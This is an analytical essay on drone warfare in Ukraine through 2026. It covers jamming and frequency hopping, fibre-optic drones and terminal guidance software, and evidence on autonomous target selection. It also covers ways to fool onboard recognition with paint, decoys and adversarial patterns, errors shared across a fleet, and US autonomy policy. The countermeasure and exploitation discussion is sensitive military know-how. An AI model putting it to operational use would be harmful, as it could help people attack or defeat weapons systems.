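A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second. The drone and the control station derive the same channel sequence from a shared key, much as the vehicles in Cox's patent derive their movements. A jammer without the key has to guess the channel or spread its power over many channels. If a link hops at random among 50 channels and the jammer can block ten, about 80% of the transmissions still get through, and the radio can resend the rest.

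Many FPV drones moved from analogue video to digital links of this kind, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews. Anyone who knew the frequency of an analogue link could watch the drone's video on a portable receiver and see what it was about to attack. Crews also began to use a much wider range of frequencies. Neither side had enough jammers to cover them all, which left lasting gaps in jamming along the front.

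A new frequency works well only until the opponent builds jammers for it. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, describes operators looking for brief weaknesses in the jamming as each side adapts to the other. A crew that keeps using the same frequency from week to week gives the opponent time to find it.

Relays extend the link over hills and long distances. One drone can stay high and pass signals between the pilot and another drone near the ground. A larger aircraft can also carry an FPV drone most of the way, as Russian forces have done with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. But a relay is also a transmitter, and losing it can cut off every drone that depends on it. Its position may also suggest where its operators and their targets are, as the relay vehicles' positions did in the San Clemente Island experiment.

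A satellite service can provide a longer link, but its owner can switch it off. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet service on 1 February 2026. According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), this soon reduced Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply routes at longer distances. Russian forces had already begun to use mesh networks, in which each radio relays messages for the others, and were looking for further alternatives.

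All these methods keep the operator in control, but they still require transmissions. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI study based on visits to Ukrainian units, describes electronic intelligence as the most reliable passive way to track enemy positions and drones. Reconnaissance drone crews are especially exposed because their equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so they can't move quickly once an opponent has located them.

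Jamming also has drawbacks for the side that uses it. Ukrainian assault troops jam heavily as they advance, which interferes with their own drones and makes them depend more on unguided artillery. The troops and artillery have to coordinate closely, sometimes down to individual platoons. An opponent who notices this habit could treat a sudden increase in jamming as a warning of an assault.

Ground vehicles have more trouble with radio because they stay low, among trees and buildings. Kostiuk and colleagues call reliable communication the main constraint on Ukraine's ground vehicles. Relay drones help but are easy to detect, and Starlink can lose its connection under foliage. Most of the vehicles still need a person within line of sight to control them at least partly.

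### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries commands one way and video the other, so there is no radio signal for an opponent to jam or detect. The pilot can watch clear video until impact and fly into a basement or down a stairwell, where a radio drone would lose contact.

Fibre-optic drones were too expensive at first. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that their company had built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 15 km would have cost $30,000. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", identified Russian fibre-optic drones at the front in March 2024. Russia and Ukraine both used cable from China, and production grew rapidly over the next two years.

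By January 2026, these drones usually had a range of 15–25 km, and later reports gave figures of up to 65 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company was offering 100 km reels in Russia by November. To reach that range, a drone would still have to carry the reel and unwind the fibre without breaking it.

The distance between the pilot and the front uses up some of the cable's range. A pilot 15 km behind the front with 20 km of cable can reach only 5 km beyond it. Pilots have to stay still while they fly, and Watling found that opponents could locate and strike them even when they used cable. Such attacks had pushed pilots further back. Most FPV kills in 2025 took place within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side.

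The cable spool also adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry and makes it slower and harder to control. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to slow down to avoid snagging their cables on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. An opponent can therefore expect fibre-optic drones to favour open ground and can watch those approaches more closely.

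Used cable stays on the ground. Around Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, so much of it built up that it wound round the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped some of them after 100 metres. In principle, an opponent could follow a cable back to its launch site, though this would be hard in a field full of old ones. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that snags and cuts the cables. A drone with a cut cable loses its link, as a jammed one does, and needs a fallback or some ability to finish the attack alone.

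Crews have found uses for the cable beyond avoiding jammers. Some send a fibre-optic drone to destroy a jammer, then send in cheaper radio drones. Others land one beside a road, where it waits silently for a vehicle. A radio drone on the ground would often lose its signal and might give itself away by transmitting.

In September 2026, Ukraine's National Guard reported that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones it used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The proportion may be very different in other forces. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* put it at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but did not explain where those figures came from. The National Guard's figure is better evidence, although it covers only one part of Ukraine's forces.

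### Letting software fly the last stretch

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target. The pilot flies the drone as usual, finds a target in the video and marks it. The software then locks on by recording what the marked object looks like. A simple version, often called "pixel lock", follows a patch of the image without identifying what is in it. Other systems can recognise types of object, such as trucks.

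The software then finds the target in each new image and adjusts the drone's course, even if the target moves. Jamming no longer stops the attack at this stage, but it can stop the pilot from calling it off. If the target drives behind a building or into smoke, for example, the software may lose track of it. The software then needs another preset rule, such as continuing to the last known position, searching again or abandoning the attack. An opponent who sees the same response often enough can learn to provoke it, as with a lost-link procedure.

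ISW (2025) explains that machine learning is easier to fit to drones when it has a specific, predictable task that needs little computing power. Following one marked object is such a task. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, an article on the CSIS report, says the software covers roughly 100 to 1,000 metres. At 60 km/h, a drone would cover that distance in 6 to 60 seconds. Crews need only about half an hour of training.

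The farther away a drone can lock onto its target, the larger the area a jammer must cover. CSIS reports that target recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. To break the link before the pilot can mark a target, a jammer must therefore cover a circle with a radius of 1 km instead of 300 metres, which is about 11 times the area. Small jammers that protect a single vehicle may no longer reach far enough.

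The software is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs about $50. Adding it to a $500 drone raises the price by 10%, so the module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate by a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%. Since even a small improvement would justify the purchase, the spread of these modules doesn't prove that they improve hit rates by much.

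### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

CSIS, whose figures are among the most optimistic, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right for drones that started at about 20%, but for those that started at 10% the improvement would be at least sevenfold. CSIS also notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Some of the successes may therefore be near misses, which could destroy a van but leave a tank working.

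The Fourth Law advertises an improvement of up to four times for its module. The company has a reason to quote its best results, and a maximum is a poor guide to typical performance at the front.

A pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade told Reuters that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away without AI targeting software, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. This is one successful mission, so it doesn't show how often the software fails.

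An experienced officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment gave Watling a much less favourable view in August 2025. The officer said pilots would never use pixel lock while they had working video, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. Most operators thought it helped against air-defence systems, other drones and jammers' antennas, which have fairly regular outlines, but preferred to keep flying by video against other targets.

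The software may have improved since then. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) wrote in July that the software's widespread adoption had largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated drone crews in early 2025. Axe pointed to frequent strikes on Russian supply convoys. The strikes show that many guided drones were getting through, but not how many failed.

Watling's officer and the more enthusiastic accounts can both be right. Suppose 100 radio drones take off and 60 get close enough for their pilots to mark a target. Jamming cuts the video in 70% of these attacks. Pilots with working video hit 80% of the time, and those without it always miss. That gives 60 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 14 hits.

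If the software hits only 50% of the time, using it only when the video fails raises the total to 60 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 35 hits. Using it on every attack gives 30. The software more than doubles the number of hits even though it is less accurate than a pilot with working video.

This example also shows why it matters which flights a success rate includes. Even perfect software couldn't produce more than 60 hits here, because the other 40 drones never get close enough to lock on. A success rate of 70–80% for all flights would require at least 70–80% of the drones to reach the locking stage. The CSIS figure is easier to believe if it leaves out drones lost earlier, or comes from places with less jamming. A fairer comparison would have the same crews attack similar targets with and without the software, and count every drone that took off.

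Terminal guidance also doesn't stop air defences from shooting drones down. RUSI found that only around 10% of Ukraine's strike drones got through Russian air defences and reached their targets, as Militarnyi reported in June 2026.

### The Molniya without a control antenna

On 1 July 2026, Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya drone with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. He said it carried "only a camera and a computer" (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*). He inferred that Russian drones were moving towards fully autonomous navigation, target acquisition and attack.

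He had seen the same arrangement in another Russian drone, the V2U, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія* (2026). He called finding it on the much cheaper Molniya "a bad sign" and asked Ukrainians to report similar finds to him or their commanders.

If his description is complete, nobody could have steered the drone or changed its target after launch. But the lack of an antenna doesn't show who chose the target, because the drone could look the same from the outside either way. A person might have entered the facility's position or a picture of it before take-off, leaving the software only to find its way there. Or the software might have searched an area for a certain type of target and chosen one itself.

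Simple equipment could explain at least part of such a flight. *Russia’s cheap Molniya drone is getting surprisingly simple upgrades* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $2 compass that helps Molniyas stay on course without satellite signals. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, reports that some Molniyas also use visual navigation. In the 1980s, an older form of visual navigation guided American cruise missiles to targets that people had chosen in advance.

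Advance selection is also plausible because the target was a facility, whose location a planner could know before take-off. A hit on a moving truck would be stronger evidence that the software chose the target, especially if it happened repeatedly where nobody could have predicted the traffic. The mission files on the drone's computer might settle the question, if they survived the crash.

Beskrestnov is well qualified to identify a drone's radio equipment, and the missing antenna is good evidence that Russia was prepared to launch a Molniya it could not control by radio. His conclusion about autonomous target selection was a forecast. Several news outlets covered the find, but all relied on him, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

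### Onboard autonomy in late 2026

Two weeks before the Molniya report, Valle (2026) wrote in a Norwegian engineering magazine article, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that people in Ukraine still flew the drones by hand until software took over for the last stretch. Valle thought that full autonomy might be technically possible but that armies probably did not want it. Kostiuk and colleagues had similarly found in February that AI mainly helped with navigation, recognition and tracking, while people kept control of lethal decisions.

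Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave much the same account in August. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports his description of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. The operator controls it through Starlink and marks a target. If the signal drops out during a steep dive, the software completes the attack. Zhluktenko said that many modern Ukrainian drones had this ability but were not fully autonomous, because an operator still chose the target.

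By then, Ukraine was using the Hornet on a large scale. In September, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cited a defence source who told Janes, a defence intelligence company, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 against targets inside Russia in three months. Most of those strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The phrase could cover anything from following a target an operator had marked to finding one without help, so it doesn't contradict Zhluktenko.

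Rozouvan also cites a Russian security source who said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew to their targets on pre-programmed routes, while operators controlled some of those sent against the most valuable targets. The pre-programmed drones navigate autonomously, but people can still choose their targets before launch.

These reports make it hard to give one figure for how many drones are autonomous. The Reset's *Drone Wars* says that Ukraine intended half the drones it bought in 2025 to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1%. That was a purchasing plan, and pilots may have flown some drones with the software entirely by hand. By late 2026, terminal guidance was in regular use on short-range FPV drones and longer-range attack drones. Pre-programmed flight was also common, but there was much less public evidence of drones choosing their own targets.

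Russia has a practical reason to develop drones that can find their own targets. AIN explains that a drone without a link to an operator can normally attack only locations its crew knew in advance. To hit moving vehicles far behind the front, Russia needs either a communications network that reaches that far or software that can find the vehicles. AIN reports that Ukrainian intelligence has already identified Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets. That claim comes from one side in the war and does not show how often Russia uses these weapons.

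Operators remained at the front, however. On 19 November 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, reported that Russia had stepped up its use of Molniyas controlled by a pilot through a fibre-optic cable. This was the same type of cheap drone that had flown without a control antenna in July. According to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), the cable-controlled drones flew about 50 metres above the ground and had a range of up to 30 km.

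## Deceiving onboard recognition, and errors shared by a whole fleet

A drone that recognises its target with onboard software does not need a radio link for the last part of an attack, so a jammer beside the target does not stop it. It still needs its camera, and the opponent controls much of what the camera sees. They can hide a truck, build a decoy, or change a truck's appearance so that the software does not recognise it.

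While the link works, these tricks usually have to fool a person as well as the software. With terminal guidance, a pilot marks the target before the software takes over, so a dummy truck has to fool the pilot first. When a drone chooses its own target, no person checks the choice. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target itself. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) also reports that no human picked the final target, but its source is Ukrainian investigators quoted in the New York Times, who belong to one side in the war.

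### What the opponent must know and control

Ordinary camouflage and decoys work on both people and software. The opponent needs to know roughly what the drone is looking for and which sensors it carries, because a plywood tank that looks convincing on a daylight camera may look cold on a thermal one. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about the software and only has to control the appearance of their own positions.

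Recognition software also makes more mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on. Snow, smoke, battle damage or an odd camera angle can cause an error without anyone intending it. An opponent can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, for example with strange paint, but has to guess what the training images lacked. The opponent also usually can't predict what the error will be, such as whether the software will miss a truck or label it a building.

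An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to cause a chosen error. The attacker takes a copy of the recognition software, or a substitute trained to do the same job, and calculates which changes to an image would be most likely to cause that error. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that led software to classify it as a rifle. This is the hardest method for an opponent to use, because they need a good model of the software and the camera has to capture the pattern more or less as designed, whatever the distance, angle and light.

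### Paint and dummies in Ukraine

In early June 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls began to circulate on social media. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) links the paint to Ukraine's growing number of strikes on supply routes far behind the front. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes white paint over the usual dark green, even on the wheels and tyres. It compares the stripes with Russia's earlier attempts to protect valuable aircraft from weapons that steer by matching their camera's view to a stored image.

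Todd Humphreys, whose team carried out the Texas spoofing test of 2012, thinks the paint can work for a while. In RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his laboratory, he explains that the stripes make trucks look unlike the images the software learned from. The drone's owners would have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the paint would then stop working. Chapple likewise reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. After retraining, the stripes could even put the driver at greater risk, since few civilian trucks have them.

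Novak (2026), in the Croatian newspaper article *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, notes that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. A pilot can easily see a striped truck. The paint is also unlikely to defeat a simple pixel lock, and its strong contrast might make the truck easier to follow. Stripes should help most against a drone that searches for trucks by itself. Photographs can't show whether they do, so testing this would require comparing losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

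Decoys are older and more varied. A Russian soldier told state media in August that his brigade sets up false targets both close to its radar and further away, along with false positions and headquarters (Vesti, *Боец ВС РФ рассказал, как выставляют ложные цели для атак ВСУ*, 2026). *Без права на ошибку* (Kolesnikov, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, describes a drone operator whose screen shows heat signatures, the outline of an armoured vehicle and some antenna masts. Only two of the targets are real. The others are heat lures, a dummy made of plywood and canvas, and false transmitters. Both outlets have a reason to make Russian troops look clever, but the equipment they describe is designed to fool people who use several kinds of sensor.

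By November, Russia was also putting out mannequins. UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) describes false firing positions intended to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026), drawing on a pro-war Russian channel, reports that mannequins imitate air-defence teams on important supply roads. A drone that mistakes a mannequin for a soldier wastes its ammunition (Miller, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

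Suppose a road has ten real air-defence teams and 20 dummies, and 30 drones attack. If the drones' software can't tell real teams from dummies, about ten drones attack real teams. If pilots with working video can rule out 16 of the dummies, the 30 drones are spread over 14 targets, and about 21 attack real teams. Jamming the video would therefore roughly halve the number of attacks on real teams, even if every drone still reached a target. An opponent gains more from dummies and jammers together than from either alone, provided the jamming starts before the pilots have chosen their targets.

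### RAND's tests of adversarial examples

The most detailed public assessment of whether adversarial examples would work in war is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by the American research organisation RAND and written by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. They imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy wanted to keep hidden. Software examined the data, and people reviewed anything it detected. The researchers left decoys for later work, so their conclusions apply only to hiding.

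They first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, which it did correctly 73% of the time, and then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal values | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
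| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. But the attackers had a large advantage because they could change every pixel of every picture directly. The pictures were also very uniform, which may have made it easy to train a substitute that closely resembled the original network.

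The researchers then tested the method outdoors, using a drone at heights of up to 400 feet to film a Jeep driving around a remote desert property with and without printed patterns on it. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three recognition models they were trying to fool. When they added such patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed versions still caused errors at low heights, where the software sometimes detected the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the printed patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

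An enemy can't choose the height or angle from which a drone films. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern able to fool a distant surveillance aircraft might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule it out for moving targets.

In a similar result for radar, small metal reflectors on simulated vehicles cut the recognition software's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. Reflectors show up as bright spots, so they draw attention to whatever they are meant to hide. In a test on software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated adversarial attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%.

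The researchers judged that adversarial examples designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic work implies. An enemy would need a lot of information and control over the camera's view, and cheaper methods such as a net or static would often work better. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected the original papers included only the best examples.

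The conclusion applies only partly to attack drones because a drone in terminal guidance, unlike a surveillance aircraft, flies up to its target and eventually gets close enough for its camera to resolve a printed pattern. But at 60 km/h, it covers the last 100 feet in less than two seconds. By then it is already pointing at the truck, so a recognition error may come too late to save the vehicle. To work from the distance at which drones usually lock on, a pattern would have to be many times larger. The Jeep test therefore gives some reason to doubt that printed patterns would protect vehicles, although both recognition software and the attacks on it have changed since 2022. Crude paint seems the more practical threat because it works by being unfamiliar and needs no fine detail.

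### When every copy makes the same mistake

A pilot who mistakes a shed for a truck loses one drone, but if recognition software makes that mistake, every drone running it will tend to do the same in the same conditions.

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones a day, each with a 5% chance of failing to recognise its target. If the errors are independent, about five drones fail each day, and the chance that more than ten fail is only about 1%. If all the errors instead come from one flaw that conditions trigger on 5% of days, the average is still five failures a day, but all 100 drones fail on those days and none fail on the others.

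A commander who sees only the average can't tell these fleets apart, but they need different plans. Sending ten extra drones will nearly always make up for the failures if the errors are independent. If the drones share a flaw, extra drones of the same kind will fail along with the others, so the commander needs a different way to attack. The 5% figure is also reliable only while the flaw is triggered by chance. If snow on a roof triggers it, an opponent who discovers this can spread white sheets over every truck and make the fleet fail every day.

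Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied this reasoning to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Different soldiers tend to make different mistakes, and an officer who notices one can intervene. A faulty autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type may make the same error at the same time. Scharre therefore argued for judging such weapons partly by how much damage they could do before anyone could correct them.

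Jamming lengthens that period because an operator who sees the first error can't recall the other drones. For drones that destroy themselves when they strike, the number already in the air limits the damage. A vehicle that carries many weapons, or keeps passing false target reports to artillery, could do more harm by itself.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. Pilots with the same training and the same wrong map can all attack the same wrong building. But a pilot who notices something odd can ask a colleague, and software doesn't do this unless its designers provided for it.

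A fleet can share a flaw even when its aircraft look different. According to AIN, AI guidance is easy to move from one type of drone or missile to another. Two drones from different factories may therefore carry the same recognition software, or different software trained on the same images. More units are also using the same equipment. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the same model of autonomous drone, made by The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). This makes training and repair easier, but a trick that works against one unit's drones would probably work against the others' too.

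Shared errors also weaken one of RAND's reassuring figures. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, the software would still detect it every 3.3 seconds, since a camera takes 30 frames a second and one in 100 would reveal the vehicle. They note that this assumes the errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so software that misses the vehicle in one frame would tend to miss it in the next. If the errors were fully shared during each pass of the drone, the software would miss the vehicle on 99 passes in 100.

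### What one captured drone gives away

Attack drones end their flights among the opponent's troops, and some fail to explode. Most reconnaissance drones that crash near the front also come down where either side might collect them. An army that uses thousands of drones should therefore expect the opponent to have several to study.

An opponent who recovers working software can run it on as many pictures as they like. RAND's test suggests that knowing the network's internal values helps an attacker less than one might expect, because accuracy fell to 18% against an attacker who knew nothing about the network and to 8% against one who knew everything. That comparison covered digital attacks, but for an opponent using paint and plywood, the main benefit of a captured drone is the chance to test designs. If one paint scheme in 20 works, finding it at the front could mean losing many trucks.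 With a captured camera and computer, the opponent can try all 20 on a parked truck, then paint every vehicle with the one that works.

A captured unit may also reveal what the drone does after losing track of its target, and this behaviour is easier to exploit than the network's finer details. If the drone flies on to the target's last known position, a driver only needs to get out of sight and turn to evade it. The Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that wreckage can be informative even without a full copy of the software.

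Owners can encrypt the software and set the computer to erase it after a crash. These measures add cost to a drone that may be worth only a few hundred dollars, and they don't stop an opponent from switching on an intact drone and watching how it responds. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the network's internal values and its training data first. Owners of cheap drones may do better to assume that the opponent has a copy of the software, and concentrate on changing the software before the opponent can make much use of that copy.

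### Mixed software

The usual reply to Scharre's concern is that a force can make its drones less alike. Suppose the 100 drones carry four different programs, 25 of each, and each program has an unrelated flaw that makes it fail on 5% of days. An average of five drones still fail each day, but the chance that all 100 fail together drops from one in 20 to one in 160,000. However, at least one program now fails on about 19% of days, usually disabling 25 drones. Most commanders would accept these more frequent partial failures to make a total failure much less likely.

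The calculation holds only if the flaws are unrelated, and RAND's results give reason to doubt that they are. The attacker with no knowledge of the network designed the attack on a substitute with a different structure and separate training data. The attack still reduced accuracy by 55 percentage points, about 85% of the 65-point reduction achieved by an attacker with a perfect copy. Programs that learn the same task from similar pictures seem to develop similar weaknesses.

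Making the programs more different can also make them less accurate. Zhang and colleagues divided the training data into three parts, built a separate network from each and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each network was weaker because it was trained on fewer examples. Under the least informed attack, their accuracy was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. The researchers concluded that reserve networks make sense mainly when theft is likely. Scrambling the pictures before they reach the network made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the network's accuracy when not under attack by 20%.

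Using different kinds of sensor is more promising, since paint that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. But different sensors can fail at the same time. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues explain that two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. The researchers recommend software that keeps tracking an object even while its identity is uncertain. Three kinds of sensor would also be too expensive and heavy for most small attack drones.

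### Updates and the time it takes to notice

A force can also replace its software before a trick does much damage. RAND's researchers estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training people to work differently takes weeks. The time needed to notice the problem varies most, because it depends on luck and on how often somebody checks the results.

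Suppose a force takes 14 days to notice a new paint scheme, five to retrain the software and two to install it on every drone. Halving the time to notice would save seven days, while halving the installation time would save one. The force can notice a decoy fairly easily if a later reconnaissance flight finds a broken mannequin. A successful disguise is harder to notice, because the drone flies past and reports nothing.

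Jamming further delays the discovery of a recognition error. If the video cuts out before the attack, the crew may know only that the drone didn't hit anything. The cause could be a fault, a defender shooting the drone down with a shotgun, or new stripes on the truck that fooled the drone's recognition software. A fibre-optic drone sends video until impact, so a force could use a few of them on the same roads to see what its other drones are getting wrong.

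Retraining also requires images, and Humphreys estimates that it takes thousands to deal with one kind of paint. This favours the side that collects and sorts more of its drone video. Ukraine's defence AI chief similarly predicted to Reuters in June that the system with more data and a better understanding of it would gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

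Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy may be able to use an adversarial attack only once if the target discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. An enemy who expects this has a reason to save its best attacks for an important day. A fleet could perform well for months and then fail during a major assault, before updated software could reach drones already in the air or in crates near the front.

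Updates can also introduce shared flaws. If a force with 100 drones installs a faulty version on all of them overnight, every drone in a previously mixed fleet will have the same flaw. Installing it on ten drones first limits the damage but leaves the other 90 exposed for longer to the trick the update was meant to defeat.

### Testing against an opponent

Ordinary trials are poor at finding shared flaws. Flying 100 identical drones over the same range on a clear day is closer to one test than to 100, because they all meet the same conditions. If a flaw appears in one of every 20 sets of conditions, a force would have to test 59 sets, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding it. A red team can be quicker because it looks for the conditions most likely to cause failures.

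The Defense Science Board, which had asked the US services for red teams in 2012, returned to the subject in 2020. Its task force found that the US government was concentrating on fielding its own autonomous systems and paying very little attention to countering those of other countries (Armistead, 2020, *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*). Counter-drone programmes were the main exception.

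The task force recommended putting one senior official in charge, setting up red teams across air, land, sea and cyberspace to look for weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and creating an opposing force so that American troops could practise against machines that behave like an enemy's. It also wanted "counter-counter autonomy", which means protecting American systems from an opponent who uses the same methods.

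Its most useful proposal for recognition software was to test resilience throughout a system's life. A test result applies only to the version tested, because retraining can remove one weakness and create another. If a force updates its drones every two weeks, the results of a six-month trial will describe software that is no longer in use. The red team needs time to look for new tricks, and a set of tests that covers all the tricks that have worked before but is short enough to repeat for every update.

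The War Department's 2026 counter-drone handbook, which draws on recent fighting, shows progress in the area that the Board had already identified as an exception, but is weaker evidence of progress on the rest. Lange (2026), who tests military drones, wrote late in the year that few people red-team autonomous interceptors, the drones that chase other drones. Lange said that most demonstrations ended with few or no targets brought down, and blamed sensors and control software that were hard to train and tended to generate their own errors. Lange offered no figures and was promoting a series of articles on the subject. But an interceptor that misses its target without being deceived is unlikely to do better against an opponent who tries to deceive it.

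## Who may decide when the operator cannot be reached

While the link works, a drone's crew can pass a difficult decision up the chain of command. If an ambulance pulls up beside the truck they are about to attack, their commander can look at the video and decide whether to proceed. Once jamming has cut the link, only three possibilities remain. The commander may have decided before take-off, for example by allowing attacks on that road only at hours when it is closed to civilians. The software may decide, by classifying the second vehicle as an ambulance or not. If neither has decided, the drone breaks off the attack.

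An order given in advance rarely covers everything. If a commander orders a system to attack a truck unless civilians are close to it, the software still has to determine who is a civilian and what distance counts as close. A more general order leaves more of the decision to the software.

### Four kinds of authority

A commander can delegate some decisions and keep others. In each of these missions, the drone has lost its link.

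| Authority | Mission | What people decided beforehand | What the drone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| To navigate | A Reaper flies its emergency route home | The route | How to stay on it |
| To continue a mission | An unarmed drone goes on photographing a road | Which road, and for how long | When each picture is good enough |
| To finish an attack on a chosen target | A Switchblade 600 follows a vehicle that its operator selected | Which vehicle to attack | How to follow it, and whether it is still the same vehicle |
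| To choose a new target | A Harpy searches an area for enemy radars and dives on one | The area and the type of target | Which radar to attack, and when |

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* includes two attack drones among its examples. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s. So for more than 30 years armies have been able to leave the choice of individual targets to a weapon, though the Harpy's targets reveal their positions by transmitting.

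When an operator selects a group of targets, it is harder to distinguish a drone finishing an attack from one choosing its own target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, and their software could identify and rank targets. The software could therefore influence which aircraft in the chosen group a drone hit.

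A drone may also be able to do more than its owners allow. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Jamming would stop a drone under this rule from attacking, even though its software might be able to carry on. Its commander would have to decide before launch whether to relax the rule, without knowing whether the link would fail.

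### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

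By these definitions, a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, whether or not the link still works. A drone sent to attack any military truck it finds on a road is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

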